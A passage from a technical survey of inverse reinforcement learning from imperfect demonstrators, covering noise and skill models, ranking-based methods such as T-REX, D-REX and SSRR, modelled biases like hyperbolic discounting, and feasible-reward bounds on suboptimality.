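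| If the direct road is really better by 1 | $\beta=1$, bias 0 | $\beta=2$, bias 0 | $\beta=1$, bias −2 |
| If the café road is really better by 1 | $\beta=1$, bias 2 | $\beta=2$, bias 2 | $\beta=1$, bias 0 |

Both explanations fit perfectly. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true $\theta$ maximises the likelihood and acknowledge that other values do too. In fact every $\theta$ does, because the personal terms can compensate for any change to it. They warn that fitting could even produce a shared reward of zero and a private reward for each demonstrator.

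The observer has to choose between these explanations by preferring small biases. When they use neural networks, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise the squared size of the personal terms, and in their gridworlds they let $\theta$ converge before adjusting anything else. For the commuters, with the $\beta$ values held fixed, the squared penalty is smallest when the direct road is better by $1/3$, the average of the three personal gaps of 1, 1 and −1. Averaging works if people are biased in different directions. But if all three commuters overrated the café by the same amount, $\theta$ would include the error and the observer would mistake it for a preference.

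The gridworld experiments favoured IRLEED in this respect, since the five simulated demonstrators had biases drawn at random around zero. Across 121 combinations of bias and noise, IRLEED's policies earned on average 30.3% more reward than those from ordinary maximum entropy inference. The advantage was greatest for demonstrators who were consistent but badly biased.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED on two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, using three simulated demonstrators who were both noisy and biased. IRLEED reached 1.55 times the best demonstrator's return on the first task and 1.28 times on the second, while the same algorithm without the skill terms reached 0.97 and 0.68 times. With clean demonstrations, the two performed about equally, as expected.

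The human data came from two Atari video games. Beliaev and Pedarsani mixed recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players.

| Average score | Space Invaders | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program's demonstrations | 1,285 | 14,760 |
| Human demonstrations | 1,801 | 17,340 |
| Learned from both, without skill terms | 755 | 8,182 |
| Learned from both, with IRLEED | 910 | 9,336 |

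The skill terms improved the score by 17% on average. But the humans were the better players in both games, and their recordings were hard to learn from because they were browser screenshots with the wrong colours and frame rate. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that IRLEED can handle mismatched recordings, but weak evidence that it can discount human mistakes. Both learned policies also played much worse than either source of demonstrations.

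A single $\beta$ per person cannot represent the shopper who is careful about coffee and careless about insurance. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduced ILEED, the predecessor of IRLEED, which can let skill vary with the situation. Letting skill vary made a difference in only one of the paper's four experiments, where the task required several different skills. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own rationality parameter. The data again determine only the product of parameter and weight, so the robot names a feature and asks for new demonstrations in which the person attends to it, such as a few careful insurance purchases by the shopper. It then assigns that feature a high rationality parameter.

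An observer who has to guess a single $\beta$ should probably guess low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in gridworld tests that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality did less harm than overestimating it, although the effect also depended on the amount of data. An observer who assumes a high $\beta$ treats every mistake as strong evidence about the reward, which would explain the result.

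### Estimates that come out upside down

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also allows skill to be negative. It learns a reward $R$ from comparisons of pairs of trajectories, where some annotators consistently give the wrong answer. The log-odds that annotator $k$ prefers one trajectory equal $\alpha_k$ times the difference in reward, where the trust parameter $\alpha_k$ may be positive, zero or negative. The model has no personal bias term, so the data determine much more than they do in IRLEED. If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, they determine the reward up to an added constant, its scale and its sign.

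The answers alone cannot determine the sign of the reward, and getting it wrong is dangerous. Reversing the reward and every trust parameter leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped planner. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the majority determines the direction of the first step. In simulations, this found the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, but never with one reliable annotator and three adversaries.

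*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture of one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, in unknown proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Actions typical of the more skilled demonstrators get higher scores, which then serve as a reward. The algorithm can mistake the optimal component for the suboptimal one, so an expert has to check a few labels, though one is usually enough.

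On simulated robots, the resulting policies outscored ILEED's in every test, though they were trained by interacting with the environment and ILEED's were not. Pan and colleagues also built the data by mixing two policies, as their model assumes, and gave the algorithm the true average share of optimal actions. When demonstrators' individual shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the initial skill estimates were off by less than 0.004. When the shares ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the estimates were off by about 0.1 on most tasks, an error as large as the shares themselves. Further training corrected many of the wrong labels, but the method needs demonstrators who differ in skill.

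### Fitting a reward to a ranking

Ranking methods are older than IRLEED and get their information about quality from outside the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which takes trajectories ranked from worst to best. It models the ranking as a series of pairwise choices by a noisy judge. The probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$ is

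$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r_\theta(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} r_\theta(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r_\theta(s)},$$

and T-REX adjusts the reward network $r_\theta$ to make the given ranking as probable as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward.

The ranking model applies the Boltzmann rule to the judge instead of the demonstrator. The demonstrations no longer have to look nearly optimal, as long as some are better than others. A reward of zero everywhere makes any single demonstration optimal, but it fits a ranking badly because it gives both demonstrations in every pair an equal chance of being preferred. If the robots that walk further rank higher, a reward for distance also implies that walking further than any of them would be better.

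Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in every game except Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Q*bert it scored 32,346, compared with 800, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in Q*bert, so that result is weak evidence that T-REX inferred the game's goal.

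These rankings came from the true scores. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations instead, they ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

### When the learner can beat the best demonstration

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a sufficient condition for improving on the demonstrator. Let $G$ be the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, $\delta$ the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $\Delta$ the largest difference between the learned policy's feature counts and the optimal policy's. If the absolute values of the learned reward's weights sum to at most 1, the learner is sure to do better when

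$$G > \Delta + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on how far the learner can fall short of optimal. Brown and colleagues measure $G$ from the average demonstration, but the same argument applies to the best demonstration if $G$ is measured from it. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, provided the learned reward is accurate. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 units of return to the bound. The observer can't check the condition, because both $G$ and $\delta$ depend on the true reward.

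Rankings help reduce $\delta$. For a reward that is linear in known features, each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane. If the planes were random, about seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of the candidate weights. Real comparisons are less informative because they constrain only the features on which the demonstrations differ. For example, if every demonstrator drives at the same unsafe speed, ranking their trips cannot reveal that the speed is unsafe.

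### Making rankings out of noise

The same paper introduced D-REX, which ranks trajectories without a human judge. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, replaces a growing fraction of the policy's actions with random ones, and assumes that noisier trajectories are worse. T-REX then learns from this ranking. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, improving on it by 77% for a simulated one-legged robot. It failed at Pong, and in Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points.

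D-REX needs the cloned policy to be better than random, and even then it may reward the policy's consistent flaws. Suppose a driver reliably reaches the office but always makes an unwanted stop for coffee on the way. As noise increases, the cloned policy misses both the office and the café more often, so D-REX would credit both the arrival and the coffee stop.

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) found a different flaw in D-REX. They proved that for three trajectories, its loss places the middle one's reward exactly halfway between the other two, whatever the noise levels. Noise of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore gives the same rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%. In their tests on ten games and robot tasks, performance instead followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the curve differed between tasks.

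SSRR estimates this curve of performance against noise. It first runs a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on the suboptimal demonstrations to get a rough reward and policy. It then adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward, and fits an S-curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve at its noise level.

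| Simulated robot | Correlation with true reward: D-REX | SSRR | Return as % of average demonstration: D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.94 | 149% | 263% |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.94 | 139% | 292% |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.97 | 189% | 341% |

Chen and colleagues also taught a robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five mediocre examples. The arm succeeded on 75% of attempts, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's.

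SSRR still gets its rough reward by treating the demonstrations as good, so it cannot detect a flaw they all share. The same researchers later pointed out, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), that using random actions to generate bad examples may miss the moments that matter and produce only a narrow range of failures. They propose degrading the trajectories systematically instead.

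### What a ranking leaves out

T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations, so it learns nothing from two that rank equally, even if together they show how to do the whole task well. For example, two couriers might deliver the same number of parcels a day, one being fast only in town and the other only on motorways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection, and also proves that likelihood and ranking estimators can keep a constant error however good the demonstrations are. A slight difference between the couriers could make things worse, because T-REX trains on short clips that inherit the rank of their whole trajectory. If the town courier ranked higher, their slow motorway driving would count as better than the other courier's fast motorway driving.

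Ratings don't require a strict order among demonstrations. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) learn from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", so two demonstrations can get the same rating. But a rating for a whole demonstration still doesn't identify which part of it went well. *SPLASH!* (2025), which adapts D-REX to long adversarial tasks, suggests that earlier ranking methods struggle with such tasks partly because their different stages are hard to compare.

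A reward learned from ranked demonstrations can also misjudge behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In an example from *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), behaviour C is better than B and B is better than A, but the observer has demonstrations only of B and C. A reward that scores C above B fits the ranking even if it scores B below A. With that reward, a learner that starts at A and tries B gets a lower reward, so it goes back to A and never reaches C.

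### Learning from failed demonstrations

The crudest ranking puts every successful demonstration above every failed one. The T-REX paper describes two early uses of it. In 2011, Grollman and Billard learned from people's failed attempts at a task, after sorting the attempts by whether they overshot or undershot the goal. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson extended maximum entropy inference to find a policy that matches the feature counts of successful demonstrations and avoids those of failed ones. Their method requires labelled outcomes and a reward that is linear in known features.

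Labeling a whole attempt as a failure can penalize the wrong actions. For example, most of a trip that ends in a crash may look just like a successful one. *TW-CRL* (2025) therefore uses the timing of events in successful and failed attempts. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) examines which failures are worth collecting for robots, arguing that a reward learned only from successes cannot reliably score failures or half-finished tasks. It also argues that failures made by altering successful recordings don't cover the mistakes robots plausibly make. *Learning from Failures* (2026) trains a policy directly on both successes and failures, without first learning a reward. It identifies conditions under which this beats training on successes alone for a single decision, and gives counterexamples in which the guarantee fails over a sequence of decisions.

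## Modelling systematic errors: biases, limited planning and false beliefs

Many human errors follow a pattern. Someone who buys a doughnut whenever they pass the shop makes the same mistake every time, and neither a noise model nor a ranking of their walks will detect it. An observer who knows the pattern can include it in the behavioural model and look for a reward that, combined with this bias, would produce the behaviour. However, each bias in the model adds another possible explanation for the same behaviour.

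### Giving in to a nearby temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied this idea to hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience. The model divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience, so value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. A person can therefore prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but take the 100 dollars when the 30th day comes.

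Their examples take place in a small town with a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops. To put numbers on one example, suppose that a walker values a café meal at 24 and a doughnut at 10, and that $k$ is 1. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps from home. The café is 6 steps from home in another direction, and the road to it passes the second doughnut shop after 4 steps.

| | Value seen from home | Value seen from the second doughnut shop |
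|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut shop | 10/4 = 2.5 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 10/5 = 2 | 10 |
| Café | 24/7 ≈ 3.4 | 24/3 = 8 |

The walker sets out for the café but gives in to temptation at the second doughnut shop and buys a doughnut. An observer who allows for random errors but not for impatience infers that the walker prefers the doughnut, because the walker chose it when the café was only two steps away. This observer then has to treat the walk to the farther doughnut shop, rather than the nearer one, as a random error.

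An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$ can explain the whole walk. If the café meal is worth $C$ and the doughnut $D$, setting out for the café requires $C/7 > D/4$ and stopping on the way requires $D > C/3$, so the meal is worth between 1.75 and 3 doughnuts. If each observer ordered this person's lunch for delivery, the first observer would choose the doughnut and this one would choose the café meal.

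In practice the observer also has to infer $k$. No value below 1/6 can explain this walk. The upper limit on the café meal's worth rises with $k$, and at $k = 2$ it is 5 doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues jointly infer a person's rewards, their beliefs about which places are open, $k$, the rationality parameter $\beta$, and whether the person foresees their own impatience. They start with every combination equally probable, then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations that make the observed walks likely. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result only because they consider a short list of possible planners.

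The walker in the table is naive, meaning they do not foresee giving in. A sophisticated person does, so the short road is worth only 2 to them. If a detour of 8 steps reaches the café without passing a doughnut shop, they take it, because it is worth $24/9 \approx 2.7$. If the detour is closed, they settle for the nearest doughnut shop, which is worth 2.5. Such a person may eat more doughnuts than café meals while valuing the café meal more than twice as highly.

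Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks by one person, two ending in a doughnut and one in a detour to the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. When 50 people judged the same walks, 54% (±7 percentage points) said that the person preferred the café. Both results were close to even, so the experiment is better evidence that the model matches people's uncertainty than that people recognise the doughnuts as a temptation. The walks were invented, so there was no real preference to check the answers against.

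Another assumption is that the undiscounted values are what the person really wants, even though the walker did want the doughnut more at the door of the shop.

### Plans that change along the way

Even knowing the exact form of the bias may not be enough to recover a useful reward. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied what unlimited data would reveal about demonstrators whose preferences reverse over time, which can happen under any non-exponential discounting.

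In their main example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. Each takes one step, and $k$ is 1. At the start, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person predicts this and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

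They give all three a Boltzmann-rational version. For the naive and sophisticated versions, they prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q-values, computed in the way that person would compute them, differ only by an amount that depends on the state. This is potential shaping adapted to the new kind of discounting. The adaptation matters because the adapted shaping can change which policy is optimal for someone with consistent preferences. A second reward for the gym shows how:

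| | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a naive person values buying at 1 more than going home, and then values exercising at 1 less than going home, so the behaviour is identical at any $\beta$. But the first reward describes someone who would like to be fit and gives in to temptation, while the second describes someone who enjoys joining gyms and dislikes exercise. A coach who discounts exponentially with $\gamma = 0.9$ would recommend exercise under the first reward, where it is worth $-16 + 0.9 \times 30 = 11$, but not under the second, where it is worth −1.

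Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment that ends within a limited number of steps. For any reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor $\gamma$. The theorem does not cover the case where $\gamma$ equals the demonstrator's discount for a one-step delay, but in some environments the problem arises even then.

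Outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. An observer who knows that the membership costs 1 and that going home is worth 0 can rule out the alternative reward. Economists often rely on an anchor action in each state, whose reward they treat as known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that sets the reward for stopping reading to zero. They warn that if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong reward.

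### Planning that stops early

Some people choose badly because they stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is hard to find, the agent goes to the blue star instead, even though the orange star is no farther away than before. Boltzmann noise cannot explain the change, because under that model an action's probability depends only on its true value, not on how hard that value is to work out.

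Jacob and colleagues give each agent $i$ a planning budget $b$, such as the number of steps it looks ahead. The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the model averages over it:

$$\pi_i(a|s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi_b(a|s;R).$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy of an agent who plans for $b$ steps under the reward $R$, and $p_i(b)$ is how often agent $i$ uses that budget. The observer fits $R$ and the budget probabilities together. Jacob and colleagues avoid a slow, separate calculation for each budget by using planning algorithms that can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. One run to the largest budget therefore also gives the results for all the smaller ones.

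Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the agents' planning budgets almost perfectly, so they attribute the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards. The test was favourable because the same planning model had generated the data, yet the method still inferred the rewards imperfectly.

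The gains on human data were much smaller. In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied how widely players explored instead of how long they searched. As expected, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. In a game where one person describes a colour for another to pick out, the budget measured how far speakers reasoned about their listeners. This budget was higher for successful pairs, but including it barely improved predictions. The chess experiment fixed the values of positions in advance, so it shows that budgets can help describe skill, but not that they improve reward inference.

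### Learning the bias from data

An observer who models the wrong bias can misread a demonstrator as badly as one who models none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

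Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward into a policy, then inferred an unknown reward by adjusting it until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's. They proposed two methods, both of which assume that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. One also needs tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. The other assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it starts with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusts the network and the rewards together.

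They tested the methods on simulated demonstrators in 14×14 gridworlds. The demonstrators used six kinds of planner, each with and without Boltzmann noise: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about where a move would lead, and underconfident. The table gives the reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the six kinds.

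| Observer's planner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned together with the rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% |

Without noise, learning the bias was on average no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an observer who assumes optimality can still identify the best square if a biased demonstrator ends up there, and going there earns nearly the maximum reward. Learning helped most with noisy demonstrators who discounted hyperbolically. With these demonstrators, the method with known rewards reached about 99%, compared with 75% to 77% for the Boltzmann assumption.

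Shah and colleagues conclude that using an approximate network loses more accuracy than learning the bias gains. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner reached 98% and the network trained on known rewards reached 87%. That conclusion is too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the learned networks reached 86% and 90%, and the exact planner reached 72%.

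When no rewards were known, the method had to assume that the demonstrator was close to optimal. When Shah and colleagues instead learned the network and rewards together from a random starting point, the inferred rewards yielded only 3% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting the optimal demonstrator's moves in new gridworlds, with 72% correct compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal planning, so accurate predictions did not indicate that the inferred reward was good. The method also makes the strong assumption of a single planner, which would fail for the shopper who is careful about coffee but not about insurance.

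### Biases that reveal more than optimal behaviour

A biased demonstrator can be more informative than an optimal one if the observer models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* explains this by noting that behaviour reveals a reward only to the extent that a different reward would have changed the behaviour.

Suppose that one action is worth a whole number $\theta$ from 1 to 10 and the other is worth nothing. An optimal demonstrator always takes the first action, so their choices reveal nothing about $\theta$. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ sometimes takes the second action, and how often they do so reveals $\theta$, but estimating that frequency may take a lot of data. To distinguish a $\theta$ of 9 from one of 10, the observer has to tell a rate of about one in 8,000 choices from a rate of about one in 22,000.

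A driving simulation in the same paper shows the effect with short-sighted planning. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars, and the observer has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so their behaviour supplied less than 1% of the information needed to identify it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead drove worse, but their behaviour supplied about half of the information, because those who put enough weight on speed left the road to overtake while the others merged.

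In randomly generated problems, nearly every type of bias was more informative than optimal behaviour at some strength. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the biases made inference harder. The demonstrators were all simulated, and the observer chose from at most 64 candidate rewards, far fewer than in the gym example.

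Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This would be risky if the observer didn't know about the training, since observers who wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. But observers who assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, often did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann noise.

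### False beliefs and missing information

A demonstrator can also choose well given their beliefs but be wrong about the facts. The town that Evans and colleagues describe has a noodle shop that may be closed. A walker who takes the long way round to the café might be avoiding the doughnuts, or might have wanted noodles and found the shop shut. The route is evidence that the walker likes noodles if they were confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

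People's explanations of such walks depended on what they knew about the walker. Those who had no background information favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation, which matched the model's inferences. A separate group of 120 people, who had seen two earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker was well informed, favoured temptation or the wish to avoid it.

Choices alone cannot separate beliefs from preferences, because beliefs add too many unknowns. With 10 states and 2 actions, a policy supplies 10 independent facts, while beliefs about where each action leads involve 180 free probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that make the problem manageable:

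- **Rational expectations:** the observer assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs match the real probabilities, which it can estimate from data. This leaves the reward as the main unknown but rules out the mistake about the noodle shop.
- **A known reward:** the observer fixes the reward and infers the beliefs. A study of professional tennis players gave them a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and then inferred how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. It also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take.
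- **Different planning horizons:** demonstrators who look different distances ahead can reveal both the reward and the discount factor, though this does not identify their beliefs about where actions lead.

Sometimes the demonstrator knows more than the observer. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records omit blood pressure. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ would infer that B's reward is higher by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ for every patient, and that a quarter of the prescriptions were mistakes.

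Benac and colleagues ask how much hidden information would make the recorded decisions look optimal. They first fit one reward to all the records in the usual way and hold it fixed. They then fit separate adjustments for each patient's record, which raise or lower the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the recorded states. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, and their average total size measures how much information may be missing.

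In navigation tasks, the measure was 1.2 when one hidden fact controlled one turn, 1.1 when one fact controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two independent facts each controlled a turn. It therefore tracked the amount of hidden information, not the number of decisions affected. Benac and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The measure was 5.6 with all the recorded features and 13.7 with only the time. Adding features that predicted little about treatment to the time lowered it only to 13.6.

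With all the features included, the adjustments also raised the share of intensive-care decisions the model matched, from 63% to 89%. This is weaker evidence, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to the same decisions it is then tested on. The method also assumes that the clinicians were nearly optimal. If a quarter of the doctors in the blood-pressure example had carelessly chosen the wrong treatment, the records could look the same, and the method would attribute their mistakes to missing information.

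## Bounding how suboptimal the demonstrators are

The models so far describe how a demonstrator goes wrong. An observer can instead assume only a limit on the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, which is how much reward the demonstrator loses by not acting optimally. For example, a racing team may not know why its junior drivers make mistakes but still have a fair idea of how far they fall short of the professionals. The observer then keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's gap stays within its limit, whether the loss comes from noise, temptation or a false belief.

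### One optimal demonstrator and several worse ones

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who watches one optimal demonstrator and several suboptimal ones. The observer knows that, from any starting state, the expected return of each suboptimal demonstrator $i$ is at most $\xi_i$ below the optimal demonstrator's.

The optimal demonstrator alone leaves the feasible reward set from the first section, with its free shaping term and its free penalty $\zeta(s,a)$ on actions the demonstrator never takes. The penalty is what an agent loses by taking action $a$ in state $s$ once and acting optimally afterwards. A suboptimal demonstrator incurs it every time they take such an action, so their total shortfall is the sum of these penalties, weighted by how often they incur them. The bound therefore adds one constraint for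 each starting state $s_0$:

$$\sum_s d^{\pi_i}_{s_0}(s) \sum_{a:\,\pi_E(a|s)=0} \pi_i(a|s)\,\zeta(s,a) \;\le\; \xi_i.$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the optimal demonstrator's policy, and $d^{\pi_i}_{s_0}(s)$ is the expected discounted number of times that demonstrator $i$ visits state $s$ when starting from $s_0$. The constraints are linear in $\zeta$, so a computer can check them quickly.

Poiani and colleagues illustrate this with two states and rewards between 0 and 1. In the first state, the optimal demonstrator takes action $A_1$ and the other takes $A_2$. In the second state, they behave identically. Optimality requires $r(A_1) \ge r(A_2)$, and the bound adds $r(A_1) - r(A_2) \le \xi$. If $r(A_1)$ is 0.8 and $\xi$ is 0.1, then $r(A_2)$ must be between 0.7 and 0.8, instead of between 0 and 0.8. Across all pairs of rewards, this value of $\xi$ removes 81% of the feasible set. The bound removes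 nothing if $\xi$ is 1 or more, or if the second demonstrator behaves exactly like the first.

A bound on suboptimality is also less informative when the demonstrator makes the mistake less often. Suppose a second commuter takes the café road every morning, and the bound is 1.5. The penalty on that road is then at most 1.5, and its true value is 1. If this commuter took the café road on only one morning in ten, the same bound would allow a penalty of up to 15. The observer would need a bound of 0.15 to limit the penalty to 1.5.

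The bounds limit how bad the untaken actions can be, but they don't rule out shaping. Shaping leaves every gap unchanged, so the commuter's shaped reward satisfies any bound that the original satisfies. Cao and colleagues removed shaping by comparing demonstrators in different environments or with different discount factors. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned Cao and colleagues' condition for when this works into a rank test on the transition probabilities, which an observer can run before collecting any demonstrations. They also proved that no number of demonstrators is enough when part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the rest of the state and of the demonstrators' actions.

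Using suboptimal demonstrators also takes more data. Poiani and colleagues let the observer query any state and action to see where the action leads and what each demonstrator would do in that state. They proved that the problem is at least as hard as with the optimal demonstrator alone. In some cases, the number of queries needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the probability of the suboptimal demonstrators' rarest action, because rare mistakes take many queries to observe.

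### Without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues keep the bounds but do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. They measure behaviour by the occupancy $d$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1, and they require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. A reward $r$ is feasible if every demonstrator $k$, with occupancy $d^k$, has a gap of at most $\xi_k$.

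Computing a gap seems to require finding the best policy for each candidate reward. Linear programming avoids this by introducing a number $v(s)$ for each state. The reward is feasible exactly when some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) \;-\; r^\top d^k \;\le\; \xi_k \quad\text{for all } k,$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The first line makes $v(s)$ at least as large as the best achievable value of the state. The second requires each demonstrator's return to come within $\xi_k$ of that overestimate. If even an overestimate passes, the true gap does too, and if the true gap is small enough, the optimal values themselves provide a suitable $v$. Everything is linear in $r$ and $v$ together, so an ordinary solver can search over both.

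For example, one of the couriers from the section on rankings drives fast only in town and the other only on motorways. Suppose each trip is equally likely to be in town or on a motorway, and fast driving earns 0.5 in either place while slow driving earns nothing. Always driving fast earns 0.5 on average and each courier earns 0.25, so both have a gap of 0.25. Suppose the observer knows this gap and uses it as the bound.

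The town courier's bound limits how much speed can matter on motorways. If fast driving there were worth more than 0.5 extra, the town courier would lose more than 0.25 on average. The motorway courier's bound limits the value of speed in town in the same way. A reward that credits only fast driving in town is therefore infeasible, although one courier would be optimal under it.

The true reward is feasible, but so is its exact opposite, which gives 0.5 for slow driving and nothing for fast driving. Each courier drives slowly half of the time, so their gaps are again 0.25. Kim and colleagues deal with this by adding a baseline policy that the observer knows or assumes to be much worse than the demonstrators. They choose the feasible reward that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average return and the baseline's. If the baseline driver is always slow, the true reward is the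 only maximiser. A planner who uses it drives fast everywhere and beats both couriers, which no ranking of the two could have achieved.

### When the set shrinks, and how close it gets

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set would give the newcomer a gap above their bound. Kim and colleagues also offer a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary:

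$$\xi_{\text{new}} < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

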